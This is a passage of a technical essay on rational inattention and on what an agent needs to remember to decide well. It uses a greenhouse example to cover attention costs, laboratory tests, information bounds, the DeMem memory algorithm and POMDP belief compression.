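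Suppose attention costs the keeper 2 per nat. The weight $e^{u/\lambda}$ for heating is $e^{-1/2} = 0.607$ on every night. The weight for not heating is $e^{-5} = 0.0067$ on a frosty night and 1 on a frost-free night. The best average probability of heating is 0.499. Multiplying each action's average probability by its weight on a frosty night gives 0.499 × 0.607 = 0.303 for heating and 0.501 × 0.0067 = 0.0034 for not heating, so the keeper heats with probability 98.9%. On a frost-free night the products are 0.303 and 0.501, so the keeper heats with probability 37.7%.

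Failing to heat before a frost leaves the keeper 9 units of utility worse off than heating would have, while heating needlessly leaves it 1 unit worse off. It therefore chooses a signal that almost never leads it to leave the heat off before a frost but often leads it to heat needlessly.

| Price per nat | Heats when frost is coming | Heats when no frost is coming | Information about frost | Expected utility before attention cost |
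|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99.99% | 3.9% | 0.59 bits | −0.23 |
| 1 | 99.97% | 14.5% | 0.42 bits | −0.32 |
| 2 | 98.9% | 37.7% | 0.22 bits | −0.52 |
| 4 | 97.6% | 76.8% | 0.04 bits | −0.86 |
| Above 5.42 | 100% | 100% | 0 bits | −1 |

At a cost of 2 per nat, reading the display perfectly would take 0.50 nats and cost 1.00, which is more than the 0.8 that a perfect reading is worth. An agent that could only read perfectly or not at all would not look. The keeper instead takes in 0.15 nats (0.22 bits), which costs 0.30 and gains 0.48. A forecast that carried the same 0.22 bits but was equally accurate on frosty and frost-free nights would be worth only about 0.35. The keeper's reading is worth more only because its errors are fitted to the utility function.

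When the price was set per percentage point of accuracy, there was a range where more accuracy added no value to the keeper. That range also disappears when the keeper can choose its errors. The first small amount of information is now worth 5.42 per nat, and further information is worth less per nat. If the price is above 5.42, the keeper ignores the display and heats every night.

The trader never reaches such a point, because it starts out indifferent and so buys at least a little information however high the cost. At a cost of 2 per nat, it makes the right sale 73% of the time and takes in 0.16 bits. At 6 per nat, it is right 58% of the time. The owner's utility function adds the two tables, and frost and tomato prices are independent, so the owner combines both policies. At a cost of 6 per nat, it therefore watches only the tomato market. At 2 per nat, it gives more attention to frost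 than to the market, although a complete price reading is worth more to it than a complete frost reading. Ranking perfect readings by value is therefore a poor way to decide how to divide attention between imperfect ones.

Multiplying the utility table by a positive constant doesn't change how an agent ranks free observations. When attention is costly and its cost $\lambda$ stays the same, however, larger payoffs make the agent look harder because more is at stake. Matějka and McKay note that tripling every payoff has the same effect on behaviour as dividing $\lambda$ by three.

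### Actions the agent never considers

Above a price of 5.42, the keeper drops the alternative to heating altogether instead of deciding each night that heating is better. The choice rule allows this because an action with an average probability of zero has zero probability in every state. Economists call the remaining actions the consideration set.

To find out whether an action belongs in the set, the agent compares its weight in each state with the average weight of the actions it already uses, and averages these ratios over states. If the result is above 1, the action should come in. For a keeper that always heats, leaving the heater off stays out as long as

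$$0.2\,e^{-9/\lambda} + 0.8\,e^{1/\lambda} \le 1,$$

which holds from $\lambda = 5.42$ upwards. Not heating would save 1 on four nights in five, but at that price the keeper can't pick out those nights cheaply enough.

The keeper's prior belief can also make looking not worthwhile. At a price of 2, the keeper turns the heater on when its signal has raised the probability of frost to 39.6%, and leaves it off when the signal has lowered the probability to 0.44%. If the season changes and frost becomes more or less common, the keeper should still aim for the same two beliefs as long as the prior probability stays between those figures, but it will reach each belief with a different frequency. Outside that range, it should act without looking.

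Matějka and McKay illustrate the effect of duplicate options with a traveller who can take a train, a red bus or a blue bus. The traveller knows how long the train takes but not whether the buses are fast. If the buses are certain to be equally fast, the traveller can ignore one of them. Painting half the buses another colour would therefore not draw a rationally inattentive traveller away from the train, though it would draw passengers away in the standard logit model, which economists often use to predict choices.

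Adding a new option can also make an agent more likely to choose an old one. Suppose an agent would ordinarily take a safe option without looking into a slightly risky one. If somebody adds a third option with a large prize in some states and nothing in others, looking becomes worthwhile, and the agent will sometimes discover that the slightly risky option is the best of the three. A new option can't make an old one more likely to be chosen if the agent's choices vary only because its tastes vary at random, so experimenters can test for this effect to distinguish costly attention from random tastes.

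### Limited search instead of limited sight

An agent may see the state perfectly but lack the time to examine its options. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) start from this limitation in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* and derive nearly the same formula. Their agent has a fixed distribution $Q$ over choices, representing its prior knowledge of which are good, and a parameter $\alpha$ for how far its resources allow it to depart from $Q$. It chooses $x$ with probability proportional to $Q(x)\,e^{\alpha U(x)}$, so $\alpha$ corresponds to $1/\lambda$.

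The agent can produce these probabilities by drawing a candidate from $Q$ and accepting it with probability $e^{\alpha(U(x) - U^*)}$, where $U^*$ is an aspiration level, usually the highest utility attainable. If it rejects the candidate, it draws another. Ortega and colleagues simulated this with a million candidate policies. Utility rose with $\alpha$ at a diminishing rate, while the number of policies inspected grew roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. Adding more policies with the same spread of utilities changed neither result, whereas an agent looking for the single best policy would have to inspect them all.

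Ortega and Braun's model differs from rational inattention mainly in where the starting probabilities come from. Matějka and McKay's agent chooses its average probabilities to suit the problem, whereas Ortega and Braun's starts with a given $Q$. With $\alpha = 1/2$ and a habit of heating every other night, Ortega and Braun's keeper would behave almost exactly like Matějka and McKay's, because 0.5 is close to the best average of 0.499. With a habit of heating nine nights in ten, it would heat on 84.5% of frost-free nights. Someone who saw only its behaviour could easily attribute this to poor eyesight, when the causes were an unsuitable habit and too little time.

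### Is mutual information the right cost?

Attention can be costly without the cost being proportional to mutual information. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) tested the general idea of costly attention separately from this particular formula. Students in New York looked at a screen with 100 red and blue balls and chose between bets on the number of red ones. They knew the prior probabilities and could take as long as they liked, so anyone willing to count could have got every answer right, but very few did. The cost in these experiments is therefore the students' own reluctance to spend time and effort.

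The first of the four experiments used the third-option effect. Students saw a screen with either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. A safe bet paid 50 points either way. In one version, a second bet paid 40 points if there were 49 red balls and 55 if there were 51. Each point raised the chance of winning a cash prize. When Dean and Neligh added a third bet, which paid 100 points if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51, students became more likely to choose the second one. Neither random tastes nor a fixed amount of perceptual noise can produce that result.

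In the second experiment a correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points. If any cost function explains a student's attention, accuracy must not fall as the reward rises, and 81% of students showed no significant violation of the conditions for such a function to exist. A fixed capacity explained the results badly, because students took in more when the reward was higher. The price version with mutual information makes the much sharper prediction that the log odds of being right grow in proportion to the reward. A student who is right 60% of the time for 5 points should be right 96% of the time for 40. Students typically improved far less than that. *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, an earlier working paper by Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean, found the same weak response, but it is not fully independent evidence because the later paper incorporates some of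 its work.

The third experiment varied the prior probability from 0.5 to 0.85. Most students used the prior sensibly, but the evidence was mixed on whether they kept aiming for the same beliefs when the prior changed, as the keeper should when the season changes.

In the fourth experiment, students only had to say whether the number of red balls was above or below a threshold. If attention had a mutual-information cost, they should have made as many mistakes with 60 red balls as with 51, because mutual information depends on the probabilities of states and not on how alike they look. They made fewer with 60. Similarly, a keeper reading a thermometer under this cost would mistake ten degrees of frost for a mild night as often as it mistook a temperature just below freezing for one, which is implausible for most physical sensors.

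Economists have proposed several alternatives to mutual information as the cost of attention. Posterior-separable costs keep its general form, which is an average over signals of a convex function of the resulting belief, but allow functions other than negative entropy. The costs that best fitted Dean and Neligh's data depended on which states are neighbours, and either were based on a generalised entropy or were nonlinear functions of mutual information.

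Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2026), in *Modeling information acquisition*, introduce a wider family, which they call $f$-information. A signal gives each reading $r$ some probability $P(r \mid s)$ in each state. The cost measures how far these distributions lie from a common reference distribution $\alpha$, chosen to be as close to them as possible:

$$I_f = \min_{\alpha} \sum_r \alpha(r)\, f\!\left(\frac{P(r \mid s_1)}{\alpha(r)}, \dots, \frac{P(r \mid s_n)}{\alpha(r)}\right).$$

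Here $f$ is a convex penalty that is zero when every ratio is 1, so a signal with the same distribution in every state has zero cost. One choice of $f$ gives mutual information, and other choices give the rest of the posterior-separable costs.

Bloedel and colleagues also generalise the choice rule. In one convenient special case, the agent still multiplies a weight for each action by an increasing function of the action's utility, but that function need not be exponential. Its curvature determines how quickly accuracy improves with the stakes, so the model can fit the students' sluggish response. To handle similar states, they propose a different member of the family, in which the agent first learns which group of similar states it is in and then which state within the group. It can then be harder to tell apart two states in the same group than two in different groups.

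The keeper's 98.9% and 37.7% therefore follow exactly from one cost function and shouldn't be taken as predictions about people. The experiments support the weaker claim that attention responds to what is at stake. For a machine, the right cost function depends on which resource limits it. If a sensor sends its data over a narrow link, the number of bits may be close to the right measure of cost. A camera that needs more exposures to tell similar shades apart has a cost function more like the students'.

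### What choices reveal

*Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2023) shows that an observer who knows an agent's cost function, but nothing about its utility function, essentially cannot test the theory by watching the agent make one kind of decision repeatedly. Almost any pattern of choices that is feasible under the cost function is close to one that is optimal for some utility function. For example, a greenhouse program that heats mostly on mild nights might be attending very well to what matters under an unusual utility function.

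Watching the agent choose from different sets of actions is more informative. For a large class of smooth cost functions, Lipnowski and Ravid show that its choices from the full set often determine what it will do with any smaller set. With a mutual-information cost one can see why. The choice rule can be turned around to give

$$\frac{u(s,a) - u(s,b)}{\lambda} = \ln\frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(b \mid s)} - \ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}.$$

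Applying this to the keeper's choices at $\lambda = 2$ gives 4.5 in favour of heating on frosty nights and 0.5 against it on other nights. The observer learns that a missed frost is nine times as bad as a wasted evening's heating, and can work out what the keeper would do if one action were unavailable. The observer does not learn $\lambda$, because multiplying the stakes and $\lambda$ by the same factor leaves the choices unchanged.

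Even testing whether attention is the source of the errors requires more than one situation. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) prove in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that, for any one prior, a suitable information cost can reproduce the choices of any standard model in which tastes vary at random. Only a change in the prior or the available actions can distinguish inattention from random tastes.

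Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, estimates tastes and attention costs from ordinary market data. The method requires one observed variable that changes payoffs and another that changes only the cost of information. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do short online tasks for small payments, these are the posted reward and the task description. Wang estimates that information costs are close to zero when a description specifies both the kind and the amount of work. In the fitted model, workers take a task 2.6% of the time at the estimated costs, 8.9% if those costs are halved and 12.9% with full information. They also respond less to pay when they know more about the job.

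These figures depend on the assumption that the cost of attention is proportional to mutual information, which fit the laboratory results poorly. Unlike earlier estimates, they don't require assuming a particular distribution of tastes or a particular relation between descriptions and costs. But they would still be unreliable if workers respond to incentives as weakly as the students did.

### How much information a given performance requires

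The keeper's table, read from right to left, gives the least information that each level of performance requires. No signal with fewer than 0.22 bits could raise the keeper's expected utility to −0.52. This calculation uses the keeper's utility function, but an observer who doesn't know what an agent wants can still infer a minimum amount of information from how orderly the agent leaves the world.

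Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd found such a result in their work on control systems, published in 2004. The world starts in a random state $X$, the agent takes an action $A$, and the world ends in a state $Y$. A blind policy chooses $A$ without any information about $X$. Let $\Delta H = H(X) - H(Y)$ be the fall in entropy that a policy achieves, and let $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ be the largest fall that any blind policy could achieve from any starting distribution. Then

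$$\Delta H \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I(X;A).$$

In the proof, we first condition on the agent's action, which leaves an average uncertainty of $H(X) - I(X;A)$ about the starting state. With the action fixed, the environment can remove at most $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ of this uncertainty. Forgetting the action cannot reduce our uncertainty about the final state, so $H(Y)$ is at least $H(X) - I(X;A) - \Delta H_{\text{blind}}$.

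A guessing game illustrates the inequality. A computer picks a string of five binary digits at random. The player may see some of these digits before entering a string. If the two strings match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs its own string. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible. A sensible strategy is to copy the visible digits and enter 1 for the rest.

| Digits seen | Entropy of the output |
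|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 bits |
| 1 | 4.85 bits |
| 2 | 4.64 bits |
| 3 | 4.11 bits |
| 4 | 2.83 bits |
| 5 | 0 bits |

The starting entropy is 5 bits. A blind player can remove at most 1 bit in this game, which happens if the computer picks only between 00000 and one other string and the player always enters that other string. An observer who sees all 5 bits disappear can therefore conclude that the player had at least 4 bits of information about the computer's string, though the player actually had 5.

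The inequality does not guarantee that a player with information will make the output less random. A player who saw the whole string and entered its exact opposite would have 5 bits of information and leave the output as random as before. The table also shows that equal amounts of information can reduce randomness by different amounts. The first digit removes less than a tenth of a bit beyond what a blind player manages, and the fifth removes 2.83 bits. An agent that valued predictability and could remember only one digit would gain very little from it.

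Entropy is a poor stand-in for utility, however. An agent that destroys the greenhouse every evening achieves low entropy, because the greenhouse's state becomes very predictable. Some good outcomes are also unpredictable, as when a poker player has to mix bluffs and folds at random to avoid being exploited. A 2026 post on an online forum replaces low entropy with a goal distribution, which specifies how likely each outcome should be. It measures the agent's distance from the goal by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under the goal to its probability under the agent.

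An agent that reaches the goal exactly can be compared with a blind policy that takes each action as often overall as the agent does but ignores the state. The divergence between the two policies' actions, averaged over states, equals the mutual information $I(X;A)$. The environment turns actions into outcomes, and this processing cannot increase the divergence, so the blind policy's distance from the goal is at most $I(X;A)$. The best blind policy is at least as close, so the agent needs at least as much information as that policy's distance from the goal.

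The post uses an umbrella example to show how its result differs from the older one. It rains half the time, and an agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one or stay at home. The goal is to be outside with an umbrella if it rains and without one if it doesn't. A blind agent can do no better than toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which leaves it 1 bit from the goal. An agent that always succeeds must therefore have at least 1 bit of information about the rain.

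Now suppose the agent succeeds 99% of the time. The remaining uncertainty about whether it succeeds is 0.08 bits, so it has reduced entropy by 0.92 bits. A blind agent can reduce entropy by a full bit by staying at home, where it is certain to fail, so we can't use the Touchette–Lloyd inequality to infer anything about what the successful agent knows. The new inequality still implies that the successful agent knows something about the weather, because it treats staying at home as a failure rather than giving credit for the reduced entropy.

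For agents that come close to the goal without reaching it, the inequality has an extra correction term and a much longer proof. The author says that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol helped significantly with the proofs, and the result appeared in a forum post, not a refereed journal. The exact case relies only on the short argument above, but the approximate case deserves independent checking before anyone uses its numbers.

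These inequalities concern information about the current state, but a policy also contains information about how the world responds to actions. In *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider a world with $n$ states and $m$ actions, in which all possible transition rules are equally likely beforehand. They prove that seeing an optimal deterministic policy provides exactly $n \log m$ bits about those rules. This is because there are $m^n$ ways to assign an action to each state, and since no action is special in advance, each assignment is equally likely to be optimal. With ten states and four actions, the policy provides 20 bits.

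The figure is the same for every reward function that isn't constant. A different reward function changes which transition rules the agent's policy is evidence for, but not how much evidence it provides. The exact equality depends on the assumption that all transition rules are equally likely, which doesn't hold in real environments because they have regularities.

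## What to store when the task is known

Careful reading at noon helps the greenhouse program only if it still has the result in the evening. Suppose its decisions are known in advance and it can store only one yes-or-no record. The keeper and the trader can each copy the one reading they need, but the owner's best record is harder to find.

### The owner's best bit

There are seven ways to divide the four possible noons into two groups. For each division, the table gives the owner's gain over remembering nothing, if the owner takes the best action for each group.

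| The bit separates | Gain on the crop | Gain on the sale | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost from no frost | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| High price from low price | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| No frost and a high price from everything else | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| No frost and a low price from everything else | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Frost and a high price from everything else | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Frost and a low price from everything else | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
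| Frost with a high price, or no frost with a low price, from the other two | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Suppose the owner sets its bit only when there is no frost and the price is high. If the bit is set, it leaves the heater off and waits to sell, for a utility of 6. Otherwise it heats and sells at once, for a utility of 3 in each of the other three cases. The average utility is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.2, compared with 3 for an owner that remembers nothing.

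When the bit is not set, the owner can't tell whether frost is coming or what the price will be. The record is still worth more than a copy of either reading, because it gives the owner half of what the frost reading could add to the crop and four fifths of what the price reading could add to the sale. It also carries slightly less information than a copy of the price (0.97 bits against 1). An owner that remembers both readings gets 4.8. Measured against that, the decision loss is 0.6 with only this record, 0.8 with only the price reading and 1.0 with only the frost reading.

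### When histories can share a memory state

If two histories lead to the same memory state, the agent has to act the same way after both. Whether they can share a state therefore depends on whether one action suits them both. To measure this, let $U(h,a)$ be the expected utility of action $a$ after history $h$, and define the gap

$$\Delta(h,a) = \max_b U(h,b) - U(h,a),$$

which is what the agent loses by taking $a$ instead of the best action. These are the owner's gaps:

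| Noon | Heat, sell today | Heat, sell tomorrow | Don't heat, sell today | Don't heat, sell tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost, high price | 2 | 0 | 11 | 9 |
| Frost, low price | 0 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| No frost, high price | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| No frost, low price | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* uses such gaps to define an "exact forgetting boundary". A group of histories can share a memory state with a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ after any of them exactly when some action has a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ after all of them. If such an action exists, the agent can take it whenever it is in that memory state. Conversely, if the agent can keep its loss within $\varepsilon$ while using one memory state for the whole group, the action it takes there has a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ after every history.

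By this test, the keeper can forget the price without loss. The owner has a different best action after each noon, so forgetting anything causes some loss. If it accepts a loss of up to 1, it can merge the noons with the same price, because heating when there is no frost wastes only 1.

The condition does not depend on whether the histories look similar or lead to similar utilities. If one frost would do damage of 10 and another damage of 1,000, the keeper can forget which is coming, because it should heat in either case. But it may need to distinguish two almost identical temperatures on either side of freezing.

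In the paper's model, a question arrives when the agent has to decide, and the agent sees it without using any memory. The boundary applies to each question separately. The agent also knows the question when it selects one of its $K$ memory states. The model therefore limits how much of the past the agent can consult when it answers, not how much it stores. A program that must fill its memory before it knows the question has a harder problem, because the histories it merges must share a good action for every question it may face.

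### How loss falls as memory grows

The paper defines a frontier that gives, for each number of memory states, the smallest worst-case loss the agent can achieve:

$$\varepsilon^*(K) = \min_{g,\,\pi}\ \max_h\ \Delta\big(h, \pi(g(h))\big).$$

Here $g$ assigns each history to one of $K$ memory states and $\pi$ chooses an action for each state. An expected-utility maximiser cares about average loss instead, for which there is a similar frontier. For the owner, the two are:

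| Memory states | Smallest worst-case loss | Smallest average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

With two states, different memories lie on the worst-case and average-loss frontiers. Recording the price limits the loss to 1 on any day. With the record that has the smallest average loss, the owner loses 2 only when there is frost and a high price, which happens one day in ten. With three states, the average loss is smallest when the memory distinguishes the two frost-free noons but doesn't keep the price on frosty days.

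Counting conflicting histories gives a lower bound on the memory that a given tolerance requires. Two histories conflict at tolerance $\varepsilon$ if no action has a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ after both, and the packing number is the size of the largest set in which every two histories conflict. If this number is greater than $K$, two histories in the set must share a state, and the agent will lose more than $\varepsilon$ after at least one of them. The paper states this bound with tolerance $2\varepsilon$, but the argument also works with $\varepsilon$. If $n$ conflicting histories are equally likely, the memory must also carry at least $\log_2 n$ bits of information. At any tolerance below 1, the owner has four conflicting noons and needs 2 bits, while the keeper has two and needs 1 bit.

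The packing number can be lower than the number of memory states the agent needs. Suppose a robot learns in the morning which of three doors it must open in the evening, when it will have time to pick up only one key. There are three keys, and each opens a different pair of doors. Any two doors have a key in common, so the packing number is 1. But no key opens all three, so the robot needs two memory states. The exact number an agent needs is the covering number, the smallest number of groups into which the possible situations can be divided so that some single action is good enough for every situation in a group.

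The covering number is hard to compute. If there are many doors, and each key opens some of them, then $K$ memory states are enough exactly when some $K$ of the keys together open every door. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-complete, so one can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in general. The paper uses this correspondence to prove that deciding whether $K$ states can keep the loss within $\varepsilon$ is also NP-complete, even if the agent knows the utility of every action after every history.

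### Learning which histories conflict

An agent that does not yet know these utilities has to learn what it can safely forget. The paper proposes an algorithm called DeMem, which separates histories only when the data show that they conflict. In its theoretical form it works as follows:

1. For each combination of history and question, which the paper calls a context, DeMem records the average reward from each action and calculates a confidence interval around it.
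2. From these intervals it calculates a lower bound on the loss that each pair of contexts would suffer by sharing an action. If the bound is above the tolerance, DeMem marks the two as a pair that it must not merge.
3. It assigns the contexts to $K$ memory states so as to keep marked pairs apart, using a fast greedy method. If $K$ states are too few for this, it raises the tolerance until the method succeeds.
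4. It keeps this assignment for a period and learns which action works best in each memory state. It then repeats the procedure, with each period twice as long as the one before.

DeMem may leave a conflicting pair unmarked if it has too little data about the pair. To collect enough, it tries each action about $1/\gamma^2$ times, up to a logarithmic factor, in every context it meets, where $\gamma$ is the size of the conflicts it should be able to detect.

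With $A$ actions, $T$ decisions and $N$ different contexts, DeMem's regret, or total shortfall from the best possible reward, is with high probability at most of the order of

$$T\,\bar\varepsilon \;+\; \sqrt{AKT} \;+\; \frac{AN}{\gamma^2},$$

again ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term is the loss from merging contexts, where $\bar\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the loss per decision under the groupings DeMem used. The middle term comes from learning what to do in each memory state, and the last from testing for conflicts. The paper also proves that no algorithm with $K$ memory states can avoid regret of the order of $T\varepsilon^*(K) + \sqrt{AKT}$ in the worst case. DeMem comes close to this limit if its groupings are nearly the best possible and it sees few new contexts.

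A conversational agent rarely sees exactly the same history twice, so the last term could outweigh the others. DeMem also keeps statistics on every context it has seen, and these do not count towards its $K$ states. The guarantee therefore applies to an agent with limited memory when it acts but ample memory while it learns.

### Tests of DeMem

All the published tests of DeMem come from the team that developed it. In a simulation, the team varied how well the description of a context predicted the best action. DeMem had the lowest regret of the methods with limited memory, and its lead over methods that group similar descriptions grew as descriptions became less informative. The team also compared the greedy grouping with the best one in problems small enough to solve exactly. With three memory states, the worst-case loss was 0.161 for the greedy grouping and 0.148 for the best one. With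 five, the losses were 0.083 and 0.082, and with eight or ten they were equal.

The team tested DeMem on real text using LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations spread over many sessions. The memory states are up to ten slots, each holding a short text summary. DeMem picks a slot for each question, and a language model answers from that slot alone. LoCoMo does not let an agent try the same context repeatedly, so the team replaced the confidence intervals with scores from two language models. DeMem generates answers from several candidate slots, and the two models score them against the correct answers. If no single slot serves two contexts well, DeMem splits the one they share.

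Other language models judged the final answers, and they agreed with a majority of three human annotators on 91.3% of a sample of 150. These are the overall scores, averaged over five runs:

| Method | With GPT-4o-mini | With GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| DeMem | 0.911 | 0.920 |
| Mnemis, the best competing system | 0.888 | 0.906 |
| The whole conversation, with no memory limit | 0.681 | 0.763 |
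| Retrieval of similar passages | 0.637 | 0.693 |

DeMem's lead over retrieval is large, but its lead over Mnemis is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (about 0.04). In MemoryArena, where tasks continue over several sessions, DeMem's average success rate was 24%, compared with 20% for retrieval.

The comparison with retrieval also favours DeMem because it gets feedback based on the correct answers while it builds its memory. In a test using a smaller language model, DeMem scored 0.490, compared with 0.466 and 0.450 for two systems that also learn from feedback or from their own memory operations. Reversing a random 20% of the feedback scores in the main test lowered DeMem's result from 0.911 to 0.889, about level with Mnemis.

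The team then tested whether similarity predicts which information should be stored together in memory. For 1,000 pairs of questions, it measured how similar the relevant parts of the conversations were. It then put the evidence for both questions into one slot, cut the text to the permitted length, and counted how many of the two questions the model could still answer. The Spearman correlation between similarity and this count was only 0.103. Similarity ranked a compatible pair above an incompatible one 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

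Retrieval by similarity delivered 66% of the passages that annotators had marked as necessary for the answers, while DeMem delivered 83% within the same length limit. Selecting passages with knowledge of the annotations delivered 89%. The difference between DeMem and retrieval was largest for questions about when something happened, at 81% against 54%. Of the 127 questions that DeMem got right and retrieval got wrong, retrieval missed the evidence in 74 and returned it surrounded by irrelevant text in 34. These proportions may not hold for retrieval errors in general, because the team looked only at questions that DeMem answered correctly.

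This is good evidence that text similarity is a poor guide to what a slot should contain, but it doesn't test the forgetting boundary directly. The boundary concerns different histories followed by the same question, whereas the experiment paired different questions and tested whether their evidence would fit into one slot. The simulation is closer to the theory because the team knew the reward of every action in it.

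When DeMem assigned a context to a slot, it split the slot only 4.6% of the time. According to the annotations, 85% of its splits separated incompatible evidence, but it missed 37% of the real conflicts. Replacing only the selection step in two other memory systems with DeMem's raised the score of retrieval from 0.637 to 0.725 and that of EMem-G, a graph-based system, from 0.737 to 0.799. Both still scored well below the full DeMem, so much of its advantage must come from what it stores and not only from how it selects.

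DeMem still uses similarity to match each question with a slot. On the annotated questions, the team estimated that choosing the wrong slot in this step caused the largest loss, 0.047, compared with 0.035 from having too few slots and 0.024 from details missing in the summaries. The three losses sum to 0.106, which is an upper bound on the error rate. The actual error rate was 0.086.

### Why the belief is enough, and often more than enough

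In the greenhouse example, each day's decisions had no effect on later ones. In a POMDP, information that doesn't affect today's action may matter next week. An agent that stores its exact belief still loses nothing, because the belief is a sufficient statistic.

One can show this by working backwards from the last decision. The expected reward of a final action $a$ is $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$, which depends on the history only through the belief $b$. One step earlier, the agent also needs the probability of each next observation and the belief that would follow it. It can calculate both from $b$, the transition function and the observation function. The best expected reward from that step on therefore depends only on $b$, and the same argument applies to each earlier step.

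Fox and Tishby (2012), in *Bounded Planning in Passive POMDPs*, call the belief a minimal sufficient statistic of the history for the state. To predict the state as well as the full history does, a summary must contain at least as much information as the belief. But an agent that only has to decide well may need to store less than that.

Suppose frost comes in spells, so that each night has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the night before. A sensor reports each night's weather correctly 80% of the time. Fox and Tishby use these probabilities in a simulation. Frost and no frost are equally likely at the start. As readings accumulate, the agent's belief about frost can take more and more values.

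The first agent loses 1 whenever it guesses the weather wrongly. However many frost readings it has had, the probability of frost before tonight's reading is below 0.8, because the weather may have changed since last night. The odds of frost are therefore less than 4 to 1. A "no frost" reading divides those odds by 4, so "no frost" becomes the better guess. The agent should always follow its latest reading and needs no memory of earlier nights.

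The keeper needs more memory in the same world, because it should heat whenever the probability of frost is above 0.1. After a long run of frost readings, three "no frost" readings in a row lower the probability to 0.44, 0.18 and 0.099. The keeper should therefore leave the heater off only if its last three readings were all "no frost", and this rule is the best one after any history. It can follow the rule with a counter that has four values: 0, 1, 2, and 3 or more. If heating cost 2 instead of 1, two "no frost" readings would be enough, and the counter would need only three values.

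The counter also shows why histories with the same best action sometimes need separate memory states. The keeper heats after one "no frost" reading and after two, but if it merged these cases, it wouldn't know whether to heat after another "no frost" reading. In repeated decisions, histories can share a memory state without loss only if one plan for responding to all later observations is best after each history.

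### Grouping states

Similar savings are possible even in an MDP, which is a POMDP in which the agent observes the whole state directly. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) describes state abstraction as treating groups of states as indistinguishable, which usually helps an agent find solutions faster. In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) set out to unify several existing rules for deciding which states to group.

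Rules for grouping states differ in what they preserve. A strict rule groups two states only if each action gives the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading to any given group from either state. A looser rule requires only that each action has the same long-run value in both states. The loosest requires only that the same action is best in both.

The loosest rule can lead to a bad plan when the agent still has to work one out. Suppose a robot can go left or right and then open a box. The left box gives a reward of 10 and the right box gives 2, but going left subtracts 1. Opening the box is the best action in either room, so the loosest rule groups the two rooms together. A robot that already has the best plan loses nothing, because it still goes left and opens the box. But a robot that has to plan with the grouped states can assign only one value to being in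 a room. It sees no benefit in giving up 1 to go left, so it goes right and ends up with 2 instead of 9. The looser rule based on long-run values prevents this error by keeping the rooms separate, because opening the box is worth 10 in one and 2 in the other.

Exact rules are of little use if no two states are exactly alike. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore study groupings of states that are only nearly equivalent. Small errors can add up over time. Suppose that each action the agent takes falls short of the best by at most $\varepsilon$ in long-run value, and that the agent discounts the next step's reward by a factor $\gamma$. Its total loss is then at most

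$$\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 at every step can cost up to 1 in total.

### Compressing the belief

An agent that can't store its exact belief has to approximate it. Poupart and Boutilier (2000), in *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs*, argue that one should judge an approximation by how much utility the agent can expect to lose by using it, rather than by how close it is to the true belief, as measured, for example, by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

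These two standards can give opposite rankings of the same approximations. Suppose the true probability of frost is 0.12. An approximation of 0.08 diverges from the truth by only 0.01 nats, but it leads the keeper to leave the heater off, for an expected loss of 0.2. An approximation of 0.6 diverges by 0.50 nats but causes no loss, because the keeper still heats.

The same researchers later looked for smaller descriptions that an agent can use in place of its belief. In *Value-Directed Compression of POMDPs* (Poupart and Boutilier, 2002), they observe that compressing the belief does not make decisions worse if the agent can still accurately predict its expected future reward.

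In the linear case, one can build such a compression step by step. The rewards of action $a$ in each state form a list $r_a$. For each action, the agent should store the expected immediate reward, which is the sum of these rewards weighted by the belief. It also has to predict the reward of taking $a$, observing $o$ and then taking $a'$, which is another weighted sum of the belief, with weights that depend on the transition function, the observation function and $r_{a'}$. Longer sequences give further sums, but eventually every new one is a combination of those already stored, and the agent can stop. It never needs more sums than there are states, and it may need far fewer.

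Suppose the greenhouse sensor reports only on frost, and tomorrow's frost depends only on today's. The keeper can then replace its belief about all four states with a single number, the probability of frost. But if high tomato prices tended to come before cold weather, the keeper would also need its belief about the price, because the price would help predict later frosts even though it isn't in the keeper's utility function.

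Poupart and Boutilier also give a procedure for finding smaller compressions that lose a little accuracy. At the time, algorithms could solve POMDPs with at most a few thousand states. To handle larger problems, their paper *VDCBPI* combines the compression with a method that limits the size of the policy.

### Models that leave out what planning does not use

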